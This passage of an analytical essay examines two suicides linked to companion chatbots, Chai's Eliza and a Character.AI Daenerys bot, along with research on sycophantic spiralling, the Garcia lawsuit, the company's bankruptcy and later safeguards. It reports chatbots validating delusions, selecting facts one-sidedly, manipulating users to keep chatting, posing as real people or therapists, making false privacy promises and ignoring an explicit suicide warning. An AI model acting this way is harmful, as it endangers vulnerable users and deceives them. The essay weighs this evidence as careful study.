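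The study estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another, either from the same party or from the other one. In its model, the effect of each such message fades with every turn. The table shows how strong the effect is, how many turns it takes to halve, and how much influence had built up in a typical message. Strength and build-up are in log-odds, a scale on which an increase of 1.1 triples the odds.

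| Who influences whom | Strength of the push | Turns to lose half | Average build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| User influences chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot influences user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User influences own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot influences own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user could sharply change the chatbot's replies, but the effect mostly faded after a turn or two. Over a whole conversation, the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages mattered far more. Mehta and colleagues compare this consistency to a flywheel, and note that it largely explains behavior that public discussion has blamed on sycophancy.

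The same pattern appears in Setzer's winter conversation about suicide. The bot protested, but within minutes one strong influence had worn off and it returned to the usual sexual role-play. This is an analogy, since Mehta and colleagues measured delusions and not romance. It still explains the return to role-play better than sycophancy does, because the bot could have flattered Setzer without changing the subject.

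The study also provides evidence that users and chatbots influenced each other. When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it fitted the logs much worse. This isn't proof, because something outside the chat, such as a sleepless week, could have made a user's messages stranger just after the chatbot's messages became stranger. Only an experiment could rule this out, and as the researchers say, it would be unethical to run one that set out to make people delusional.

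### Can a bot persuade without trying?

Sycophancy and persuasive skill should look quite different in a transcript. A sycophantic bot takes its position from the user and changes it when he does. A skilled persuader keeps to a position the user doesn't share and gets him to adopt it by finding out why he disagrees, answering his objections, and trying another approach when one fails.

But a bot can change someone's mind without any of that skill. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a user who weighs evidence perfectly by the rules of probability and talks to a bot that tends to agree. The user could still grow more and more confident in a false belief. This could happen even when the bot was prevented from making anything up, because it could choose which true facts to mention.

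In an invented example, a man gives a 10% chance to the idea that only a machine can save the planet. The bot mentions five true facts, each twice as likely to come up if the idea is right as if it is wrong, and leaves out all the facts on the other side. If he takes the five as a fair sample, his odds double five times, from 1 to 9 up to 32 to 9, and he ends up 78% sure. Each step in his reasoning was reasonable. The bot said nothing false and never argued for the idea, but it supplied only facts that suited him.

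Unlike simulated users, real ones get bored, sleep and talk to other people. But they also have a weakness that the simulated user lacked. Garcia's complaint quotes a Google paper whose authors include Shazeer and De Freitas. The paper acknowledged that people extend social expectations to human-like chatbots even when they know the chatbots aren't human. A plea from Daenerys could therefore move Setzer whether or not he believed a person had sent it.

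There is a decent case for calling this persuasion even if the bots intended nothing, because we judge an advertisement by its effect on the people who see it. At Chai, the reward model served as a substitute for intent by picking out the replies that had worked on earlier users. Moore and colleagues also cite research by Julian De Freitas (not the Character.AI founder) and two co-authors, who found that companion apps used emotionally manipulative tactics when people tried to end a conversation.

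But these examples concern keeping a user in the chat. That goal is nearly the opposite of wanting him dead, commercially as well as morally, and selecting chatbots for longer conversations does not train them to argue for suicide. Roine and colleagues write that chatbots have no communicative intent, but also that they are dangerous because they can persuade and manipulate. These claims are consistent only if "persuade" means little more than "affect".

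The word "persuasion" is better kept for cases where an argument or appeal changes what someone believes or intends, and the transcripts are best checked for these line by line. The Daenerys bot did make appeals, as when it told Setzer that it couldn't go on alone, but the published chats show no sign of a fixed goal behind them. Somebody trying to talk a boy into suicide would have welcomed it when he raised the subject himself, but the bot told him not to talk like that. The same check isn't possible for Eliza, because no published message shows Pierre having second thoughts. Eliza's reply to such a message would have shown whether it accepted his doubts or urged him back toward suicide.

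## Did the conversations cause the deaths?

A transcript can show that a bot urged someone on, but not what he would have done if he had never talked to it. The two families also make different accusations. Pierre's widow, Claire, is convinced that he would be alive if he had never met Eliza. Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, told the Senate that her son's death was avoidable. That could be true even if he was in danger before he found the app, as long as a safer product would have got him help. People who say a chatbot "caused" a suicide may mean any of three things:

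| Claim | What it compares | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| He would have lived without the bot | His life with the bot and the same life without it | Signs that he wasn't heading for suicide anyway, and that the chats supplied a motive, a plan or a final push |
| The bot made his distress worse | His state before he used the app and his state while using it | A record of his earlier health, and changes that follow his use of the app more closely than they follow anything else |
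| The bot failed to prevent a death that was already likely | The bot he had and a safer one | A clear warning in the chats, and a realistic chance that acting on it would have saved him |

A death usually has several causes. If a candle sets fire to a curtain and the house burns down, removing either the candle or the curtain would have prevented the fire. Likewise, finding an illness or a gun in one of these cases doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause. Any claim that the person would have lived without the conversations also needs a time limit, because it is much easier to argue that someone would have survived a particular night than that they would have recovered.

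### Pierre

La Libre reports that the psychiatrist Pierre saw from time to time shared Claire's view and was very shocked by his death. That opinion is some evidence, since the psychiatrist had met Pierre more than once and evidently didn't expect his death. But La Libre gives the opinion in a single sentence, without reasons, and doesn't say whether the psychiatrist had read the chats.

Suicides often surprise doctors too. *Chatbots and Suicide* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), by the suicide specialist Stacey Freedenthal, cites a study of suicides in which half of those who died had said in their last week that they weren't thinking of killing themselves.

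The main evidence against Claire's view is that Pierre was already getting worse in the two years before he began talking to Eliza. He had put aside his doctorate, cut himself off from his family and lost hope of any human answer to climate change. Someone entering a severe episode might well start typing frantically to a chatbot, so his six weeks of heavy use may have been partly a symptom of his decline.

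The emergency visit a year earlier can support either answer. Claire was worried enough to push him to go, so he had probably been in serious trouble before. But the psychiatrist prescribed nothing and, according to Claire, told him he was "an original", and he lived for about another year without treatment from that visit. This suggests that his illness alone wasn't quickly fatal. La Libre doesn't say whether he was suicidal at the time of the visit.

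In their closing exchange, Eliza asked Pierre whether he had been suicidal before. He said he had been once, after what he took to be a sign from her. Read literally, this means he had never been suicidal before he met the bot. This is the most direct evidence for Claire's view, but Pierre was writing to a character he was in love with, possibly as part of a farewell scene.

If the overdose mentioned in the same exchange really happened, Pierre had recently survived a suicide attempt, and a previous attempt is one of the strongest known warning signs of suicide. His death may therefore already have been likely by the time of his last conversation. But the overdose came after he started talking to Eliza, so it can't count as a risk that existed beforehand.

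The best argument that the Belgian man would have lived without the chatbot is that his plan depended on it. He offered to die if Eliza would save the planet, and he could only make that offer to an AI that answered him. A man in his state could have found another bargain, perhaps with God, but nobody has reported that he was looking for one before January 2023.

Eliza very probably made Pierre worse, because he came to confide mainly in the chatbot and, by La Libre's account, it never contradicted him. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that he would have survived that winter without it. We can't know whether he would have recovered from his illness.

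### Setzer

Setzer's decline is better documented, and he was healthier when it began. *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (Roose, 2024) reports that he was diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child but, according to his mother, had no previous serious behavioural or mental health problems. Within two months of joining Character.AI, he was withdrawn. He lost interest in Formula 1 and in playing *Fortnite* with his friends, and his grades fell.

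Lost sleep is the clearest link between the app and the harm. Garcia's complaint lists six citations her son received for lateness because he couldn't wake up, in addition to the demerit he got for falling asleep in class after a very long session. Losing sleep night after night makes most teenagers more miserable, whatever the cause, so the app could have harmed him this way even if every message had been harmless.

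Setzer's withdrawal is harder to interpret. Barron writes that on a family holiday in September 2023, Setzer stayed in the hotel room talking to Daenerys while his brothers swam. The bot may have drawn him away from his family, but depression often begins at about his age, and a boy becoming depressed would also drop basketball and stay in his room. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted adolescents' later dependence on AI. Setzer could have turned to the bots because he was unhappy, and continuing to talk to them could then have made him unhappier.

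His diagnoses of anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder also don't settle whether an illness drew him to the bots or the bots helped produce it. They date from late 2023, at least six months after he started using the app, and the therapist who made them didn't know he was using it.

Sewell Setzer's trouble at school became a separate cause. Barron reports that by February 2024 he was on behavioural probation, one step short of expulsion. The trouble at school led his parents to take his phone for the rest of the school year, and he died five days later.

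Garcia first thought of those five days as withdrawal from an addiction. After reading more of the chats and the journal, she decided instead that losing Daenerys had felt to him like a bereavement. She told Barron that he was "grieving someone in his mind". She had unknowingly cut him off from what seemed to him a best friend or a first love.

Her explanation fits the pain he described in his journal. It also explains how taking away a harmful product could have made him more desperate. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of how users react to interruptions in their relationships with AI companions, predicts that the consequences will vary with the relationship and with how the interruption happens. Setzer believed Daenerys was waiting for him and knew he wouldn't get the phone back for about three months, which was probably close to the worst case.

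But losing contact with Daenerys doesn't explain everything. He had talked about suicide in September and again in the winter, when he still had his phone, so losing it can't have started those thoughts. On the last evening he found the phone and could talk to her again. If missing her had been the whole problem, that should have brought some relief. Perhaps he expected his parents to take the phone away again, or already believed that he could join her for good. The separation more likely turned existing suicidal thoughts into a plan than caused the thoughts.

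Berens, in *Move fast and kill kids*, cites UCLA psychologist Benjamin Karney's view that Setzer had other challenges in his life as well as access to his stepfather's gun. Easy access to a gun makes it more likely that someone will die in a crisis, and Setzer might have survived that evening without it. According to the complaint, he found the gun while searching for his confiscated phone. If so, taking the phone away inadvertently led him to the gun.

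But he had mentioned the gun to a therapist bot five months earlier. His parents and his therapist never learned of that message. If they had, they would almost certainly have removed the gun and treated him as a boy in danger rather than one who spent too long on social media. The warning was explicit and there was plenty of time to act, which is strong evidence that the app failed to prevent his death.

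As with Pierre, there is good evidence that the bots made Sewell Setzer worse, mainly his lost sleep and his journal. It is less certain that he would have lived without them, though the claim has more support than it does for Pierre, because Setzer had a shorter history of illness and by the end was longing for a character who answered him. He might have become depressed anyway, and teenagers have built fantasies of "shifting" to other worlds without any chatbot, but Setzer also received a chatbot reply urging him to hurry.

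### The case that this is a moral panic

Sceptics start from the fact that suicide is common enough for some chatbot users to die by it for unrelated reasons. Freedenthal puts the worldwide total for 2023 at 720,000 deaths, or about 9 per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 90 in every million users of an app would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect on anyone. By December 2025 she had counted 11 suicides publicly linked to chatbots, and she was careful to write "linked to" rather than "caused by".

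They also point out that people have blamed new entertainment for suicides many times before. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* lists four lawsuits:

- In 1985, parents sued Ozzy Osbourne over the song "Suicide Solution".
- In 1990, the band Judas Priest faced a suit over subliminal messages that, according to the essay, weren't there.
- In 2002, the makers of the online game *EverQuest* faced one over the death of a 21-year-old player.
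- In 2021, a father sued Netflix over the series *13 Reasons Why*.

Barron adds a similar suit over *Dungeons & Dragons*, and one over *Mortal Kombat* brought by a mother who believed the game had inspired her son's friend to kill him. These cases generally failed. In the suicide cases, a grieving family blamed something the dead person had listened to, watched or played that millions of other people had enjoyed safely.

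Freethink then argues that the chats are much less damning than the headlines. It quotes more of the Daenerys bot's notorious "not a good reason" reply, which continued, "You can't do that! Don't even consider that!" It also interprets the pain Setzer feared as the pain of an execution, which would make this the same conversation Barron describes, in which Setzer imagined being put to death for a crime. The essay suggests that "come home" was only a request to return to the fictional world.

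The essay is mostly right about the messages. The rest of the reply makes the disputed sentence look even less like encouragement. But the messages are only relevant to the accusation that the bot talked him into suicide. The claim that months of nightly use wore him down doesn't depend on any message about suicide, and the essay hardly discusses his sleep, his schoolwork or his journal. It does concede that the bot warned nobody, and that a lawyer might reasonably call this negligence.

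Several of the old lawsuits failed partly because US law protects songs and games as speech, so their failure doesn't show that the works were harmless. Researchers have disagreed about *13 Reasons Why*, but Freethink cites only the conclusion that watching it didn't predict suicide. Even if the public reaction to Setzer's death is a panic, as the critics Roose describes believe, the product could still have done harm.

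Techdirt's *Human Problems* makes the related complaint that blaming technology keeps people from fixing the social problems behind such deaths. That is a fair warning about policy, but it isn't evidence of what happened to Setzer.

### A song gives everyone the same words

A chatbot answers the person using it, which is the best reply to the comparison with songs. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) develops this point, treating chatbots as a kind of fiction and comparing them with novels and video games. The title refers to Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which was followed by reports of suicides among young men. A later researcher named such contagion the "Werther effect". If that account is right, even a fixed text can contribute to suicides.

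A chatbot could influence its users more strongly than a novel like Goethe's *Werther* influences its readers. It builds a story around the user's own life instead of giving everyone the same one. The chat has no ending at which the user would put it down and think about it, and it appears on the same phone and in the same kind of window as messages from friends. The company can also watch how people use its bot and change it the same day, while Goethe couldn't revise copies that readers already had.

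Eliza, the Chai chatbot, asked Pierre whether he had been thinking of it when he took an overdose, an exchange that a listener could not have had with Ozzy Osbourne's song. Coincidence could easily explain why a man who died by suicide had a popular app on his phone, but not why he had offered his life in a bargain with the chatbot.

The reply shows only that a chatbot could influence someone more than a song does, not that these two bots did. Responsiveness can also help, as when a chatbot tells a user that it won't let him hurt himself. And Voinea and colleagues are mainly arguing about moral responsibility, which requires only that a company could have foreseen and reduced a risk. Their paper starts from the claim that Eliza encouraged Pierre to kill himself and offers no new evidence for it.

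### Surveys and experiments

Before any lawsuit or backlash, the best-known finding about companion chatbots and suicide was hopeful. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used the companion app Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) wrote, without being asked about suicide, that Replika had stopped them from attempting it.

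The survey dates from late 2021, when Replika differed from Chai and Character.AI. Clinical psychologists had written some of its dialogue, and it immediately referred anyone who used certain words about suicide to a crisis line. The study had no comparison group of students who didn't use Replika. It could include people who felt the app had saved them, but not anyone who had died. Bethanie Maples, the study's lead author, later told Roose that she didn't think AI companionship was inherently dangerous, but that there was evidence of danger for depressed and chronically lonely users.

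Newer research gives mixed results, partly because it measures different things:

- **Short-term relief.** *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to a companion bot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person.
- **Three weeks of use.** A randomised trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) had 183 people either chat daily with a companion bot or play word games for 21 days. The bot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.
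- **A year of ordinary use.** Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier. On a broader measure, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling disconnected.

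*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users in the United States. Heavier use overall was associated with higher well-being, but people who used the bots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being (a coefficient of −0.48), especially if they used them intensively and confided a lot. That combination describes Setzer well. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't show whether companionship lowered well-being or unhappy people sought companionship.

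Some of these users also donated their chats. Romantic role-play appeared in 68% of the sessions, and requests for emotional support appeared in about 80%. Setzer's mix of romance and confession was therefore normal for the app, at least among adults willing to share their logs, so it can't by itself explain why he died when nearly all the others didn't.

The follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the bots more at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who kept doing so had slightly lower well-being. Through this route, a user one standard deviation above average in intensity of use would end up lower in well-being by only about 3% of a standard deviation.

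Less time with other people seemed to account for most of the link. But the researchers measured that time only in the second survey, so people may have turned to the bots because they already had little company, rather than losing company because of the bots. Almost two-thirds of the original group had also dropped out.

All the Character.AI participants in both studies were adults. The evidence about teenagers is thinner and more alarming. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These figures measure what the teenagers believed, and people can read the same reply very differently, as they did with the Daenerys bot's garbled sentence. Still, a reply that a teenager takes as encouragement may be dangerous even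 if an adult would read it differently.

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a review by Chung and colleagues of 36 cases reported in the media, in which the worst outcomes were disproportionately among adolescents. This may partly reflect media selection, since newspapers are more likely to report a child's death than an adult's.

### Why an average can't settle one death

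None of these studies measured deaths by suicide, which are a very different outcome from a small change on a well-being scale. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, concludes that researchers have documented harms in some groups of users but have "not yet quantified" them as causal effects across the population.

Even a perfect study of deaths would leave the question about Pierre and Setzer open. Suppose that an app raises its users' risk of suicide in a year from $p_0$ to $p_1$ and never saves anyone. The share of deaths among its users that wouldn't have happened without it is

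$$1-\frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

If an app raises its users' risk of suicide from 10 in 100,000 to 15 in 100,000, it is responsible for a third of the suicides among them. We can't tell from this which third, so if we know nothing else about a user who died, we can say only that there was a one-in-three chance he would have lived without the app.

An average can also hide harm completely. In a hypothetical group of a million users, 100 would die in a year without the app. The app keeps 30 of those people alive but leads 30 others to their deaths. There are still 100 deaths, so a study would find no effect, although 30 of the dead would have lived without the app. The students who credited Replika with saving them and the mother who blames Character.AI could all be right.

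Details about a particular person can change the estimate much more than an average does. Pierre's first week of chats would show whether he was already talking about dying when he began using Eliza. Setzer's parents had taken his phone away several times before February 2024. His messages and school records from around those dates could show whether a few days without the Daenerys chatbot usually left him calmer or more desperate, which would be better evidence about his death than another thousand survey responses.

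## What did the court decide in Garcia v. Character Technologies?

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* that nearly all of the claims brought by Sewell Setzer's mother could go forward if everything she alleged was true. The case settled before a jury heard any evidence, and no court has found that a chatbot caused Setzer's death.

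### The claims and the defence

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her central claim was that Character.AI was a defective product whose defects led to her son's death. This is a strict liability claim, which plaintiffs favor because a manufacturer can lose even if it was careful.

The defendants replied that Character.AI is a service, so product law doesn't apply to it. Their main argument was that the First Amendment protects the chats as speech. They relied mainly on the users' right to receive that speech rather than the company's right to publish it. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that this choice lets the company avoid calling itself the publisher of what its bots write, which could hurt it in a defamation suit.

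The defendants made these arguments in motions to dismiss, which are requests to throw out a case based on the complaint alone. Conway therefore considered only whether Garcia's allegations stated a plausible legal claim. She copied the last exchange with the Daenerys bot from the complaint, but she didn't check it against the logs or rule on what it meant.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Conway agreed with the company that a business can defend its customers' rights. One precedent she cited was a case in which a beer seller challenged an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Character Technologies could likewise defend its users' right to receive the chatbots' output if that output was speech.

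Character Technologies compared its bots to characters in video games and to people on social media. Judge Conway thought the company had said they were similar without explaining how. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and she wanted to know how a language model's output does the same.

She turned instead to a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media. Barrett asked whether a human being would have made an expressive choice if a platform told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and left the judgment to the tool. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like that situation, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

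The judge declined to decide the question. The company could have raised it again after both sides had gathered evidence, and Goldman suspects its lawyers read the words "at this stage" as an invitation to do so.

### Defects in the app, or ideas expressed in it

American courts don't usually treat words, images or ideas as products. Conway cited failed suits over *Dungeons & Dragons* and *Mortal Kombat* as examples. But she also cited a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver sued the company, alleging that the design of its app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated that app as a product because the complaint was about how the app worked, not about anything it expressed.

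Conway made the same distinction, holding that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She found that the suit complained about both content (the sexual conversations and the bots' remarks about suicide) and design. The design complaints were that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms, such as stuttering or writing "Uhm".

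Her decisions on the separate claims were as follows:

| Claim | What Garcia alleged | What Conway decided |
|---|---|---|
| Defective product | The app's design was dangerous | Goes forward, for design defects only |
| Negligence | The defendants released an app they knew could harm people | Goes forward, because they created a foreseeable risk and could control it |
| Negligence by breaking a statute | The bots' sexual role-play broke a Florida law on simulated sex online with under-16s | Goes forward, because neither side had properly argued whether text can count |
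| Failure to warn | Garcia would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers | Goes forward |
| Deceptive trade practices | Bots insisted they were real people, and some posed as therapists | Goes forward |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendants profited from Setzer's subscription fees and personal data | Goes forward |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The defendants' conduct was outrageous | Dismissed for good |

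The last claim failed because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact. Conway added that any outrageous conduct was aimed at Setzer, not at his mother, who wasn't present when it happened. Conway didn't otherwise discuss how outrageous the conduct was.

### What she said about causation

Conway came closest to discussing the cause of Setzer's death in her passage on product law. She wrote that interactions with the characters may have ultimately harmed him, but that those interactions "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She called the defects "alleged" because she was describing Garcia's theory and had no evidence in front of her.

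The theory is weaker for the missing age check than for some other defects. Setzer was old enough under the company's own rules, so a check would have let him in. To blame the missing check for his death, Garcia's lawyers would have had to show that the company would have treated a user it knew to be 14 differently, such as by giving him a tamer bot or alerting his parents.

The causal link is clearer in the failure-to-warn claim. Garcia alleged that if she had known the dangers, she would have stopped her son from using the app and looked for more help. The defendants objected that she hadn't alleged that she usually read software warnings or used parental controls. Judge Conway knew of no authority that required Garcia to allege this. At trial, though, the defendants could have asked how any warning would have reached Garcia, who didn't know that her son was using the app.

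### Google and the founders

Google argued that it neither made nor distributed Character.AI. In 2021 it had refused to release LaMDA, the chatbot that Character.AI's founders built before they left Google. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to Character.AI's model and brought both founders back.

Conway let the claims against Google continue on two theories. One was that Google had supplied a component of a defective product. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing hardware. It would not have been enough that Character Technologies used ideas Google had already made public.

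The other theory was that Google had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing. That requires actual knowledge, and Conway thought a jury could infer it from the warnings Google's researchers wrote about such models. Goldman objects that Conway couldn't yet consider what either company had done about those warnings after 2021. Google has said that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google never had a role in designing or managing its model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026).

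The founders also argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence on this and let the founders raise the argument again after 90 days. Shazeer raised it again, and Garcia's lawyers responded with the September 2025 brief that mentions Setzer's blacked-out message.

### Where validation, immersion and steering fall

The accusation that the bots steered users toward suicide is the gravest one, and it fits product law worst. It depends on particular sentences, such as the Daenerys bot's "please do my sweet king", and Judge Conway had classed the bots' remarks about suicide as content rather than design. Even if Garcia's lawyers had proved that this sentence caused her son's death, the defendants could have replied that the claim was about the bot's words, not the app's design.

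A chatbot's validation of its users is easier to describe as a defect, at least when training has made it habitual. A lawyer can attack the habit without objecting to any particular idea the bot expressed. The chats would then be evidence of the defect, much as a crash can be evidence of bad brakes.

Role-play immersion falls between the two. Conway counted human mannerisms as a design choice, although "Uhm" is as much a part of a bot's reply as "come home". Staying in character when a user may be in danger could be a design choice in the same sense. Garcia blamed the design in her written testimony to the Senate, which described chatbots "designed by an AI company to seem human, to gain trust".

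The most natural design claim is that the app failed to interrupt the chat in a crisis. That claim is compatible with all three readings of the transcripts, so a jury could have found the app defective without deciding whether the bot validated Setzer's thoughts, role-played or steered him. Even a full win for Garcia might not have settled the argument about the transcripts.

### The critics and the plaintiff's answer

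Goldman thinks Conway's distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argues that design choices are part of a developer's expression, and that an app can't be defective for lacking an age check if the First Amendment bars the government from requiring one. He qualified the age-check argument with "until we hear otherwise", and it became considerably weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with a lot of sexual material.

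His objection is stronger for mannerisms than for age checks. A company could add an age check or a reporting button without changing what its bots write, but removing the stuttering or the endearments would change the text. A court that called those mannerisms defects would therefore be regulating what the bots write, at least in part.

Goldman argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the open question is who the speaker is. He also criticizes Conway for not discussing an Illinois ruling that rejected, on First Amendment grounds, similar claims about the game platform Roblox. But he is uncomfortable celebrating a listener's right to receive words when the listener was allegedly addicted to them and used them for self-harm.

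The most careful argument from precedent is in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. It notes that Barrett was writing about platforms that sort or remove other people's posts, while Character.AI's bots produce new text. Barrett was also concerned with the platform's rights as a speaker, whereas Conway had just accepted that this case depended on users' rights as listeners. This last point is hard to answer, because if the right belongs to the reader, it shouldn't matter so much whether a human chose the words.

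Garcia's complaint included her son's lost sleep, so AEI overstates when it says the whole case is about whether a chatbot's words caused harm.

Character Technologies asked Conway for permission to appeal immediately, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, filed a brief in support. FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, describes Conway's analysis as cursory. In its brief, FIRE argued that AI output deserves the same protection as expression created with any other tool. That comparison fits a politician who drafts a speech with a chatbot better than it fits the Daenerys bot, because nobody at the company had chosen the bot's lines or seen them before Setzer did.

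Garcia's lawyers answered that the company couldn't assert its users' rights, and that a model's output isn't speech because no one intends to express anything by it. Conway rejected the first argument and didn't fully adopt the second. She agreed with the defendants that the intent test comes from cases about conduct, such as flag burning, but she still thought speech has to be expressive.

Dinçer (2025) overstates the ruling in *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*. Dinçer, who works for the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the suit, writes that Conway decided the mathematics behind the chatbots does not amount to an intent to express a message. Conway made no such finding and said only that the defendants hadn't yet convinced her.

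### The settlement

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle" (Gulf News, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). The agreement covered Character Technologies, both founders and Google. Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas.

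Conway dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finish the paperwork or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court filings didn't disclose the settlement terms (Associated Press, 2026), so the public doesn't know how much the companies paid, whether they admitted anything, or whether Garcia and her lawyers may still discuss the chats.

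The settlement is poor evidence of who would have won. Companies settle weak claims to avoid publicity, as well as strong ones to avoid a verdict against them, and a family may prefer certainty to years of appeals.

The trial due in November 2026 did not take place. It would have been the first chance for a jury to compare the extracts in the complaint with the fuller logs, and for the company to produce the original versions of the replies that Setzer edited. Expert witnesses could have argued under cross-examination about how much the separation from his phone, the lost sleep and the bot's last messages each contributed to his death.

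### The bankruptcy and the chat archive

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the company's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. It planned to sell the app and its users' chat histories at auction.

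In late October the Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous". The office also quoted a Character.AI bot telling a user that it would share nothing without the user's explicit permission, though the bot had no control over what the company did with the chats. The court ordered the ombudsman's appointment.

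State attorneys general objected to the sale on 20 November, 42 of them according to Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*. The archive covers more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG on AI selling user conversations* (2026). It includes conversations about self-harm and suicide, and each chat is linked to a profile, an IP address and any risk score the company assigned to the user.

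The states mainly objected that the contract put no limits on the buyer, which could ignore the old privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data, or resell the chats. They also distrusted the only bidder then known, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed the day before Character Technologies chose its offer as the starting bid. At a minimum, they wanted the court to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data from the sale.

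Smirks and Pangs won the auction anyway. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at more than $32 million. CNA reports that $24.7 million of that was cash and that a venture fund called Octave backed the buyer. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology.

The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says the chats are moving with the app so that users can keep their characters and histories, and that no accounts of users under 18 will transfer. Excluding those accounts meets part of the states' demand. But the company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to children, and for years it took users' word for their age.

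The sale still needs the court's approval. Geoghegan (2026) reports in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* that the hearing is set for 7 and 8 December 2026, but that on 3 December the attorneys general and the privacy watchdog asked the judge to delay it by a week. As of 5 December, no ruling on that request had been reported.

Setzer would be 17 now. If he registered with his real date of birth, his chats should stay out of the sale, but the company hasn't said what it will do with the records it keeps. If it deletes them, his bots' unedited replies could be lost, unless the lawyers obtained copies during the suit.

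## Would later safeguards have interrupted these conversations?

Most safeguards that Chai and Character.AI added after the two deaths respond to explicit talk of suicide. They would probably have interrupted several of Setzer's conversations, but not the published part of his last one. They might also have interrupted Pierre's conversations with Eliza, depending on whether the software checked only his messages or her replies too.

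### What the companies changed

- Around the end of March 2023, days after La Libre's story, Chai began showing a crisis notice beneath messages when a conversation turned to suicide.
- In October 2024, the week Garcia sued, Character.AI announced a pop-up with a suicide helpline. NewsNation's *Woman says teen son died by suicide amid relationship with AI chatbot* quotes the company's statement that "certain phrases" from the user trigger it. CBS News reported that the company also planned a notice after an hour-long session and a revised reminder that the bot isn't a real person.
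- In December 2024, Character.AI moved teenagers to a separate model with tighter limits on romantic content, according to CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*. OODA Loop's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* adds that minors would lose the ability to edit bots' replies.
- On 29 October 2025, the company announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports a limit of two hours a day in the meantime and a new system for checking ages.

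It isn't clear how well Chai's notice worked or how long it lasted. Motherboard's reporters still obtained information about suicide methods after Chai introduced the notice. eSafety later found that Chai didn't direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, although the notice was meant to do that.

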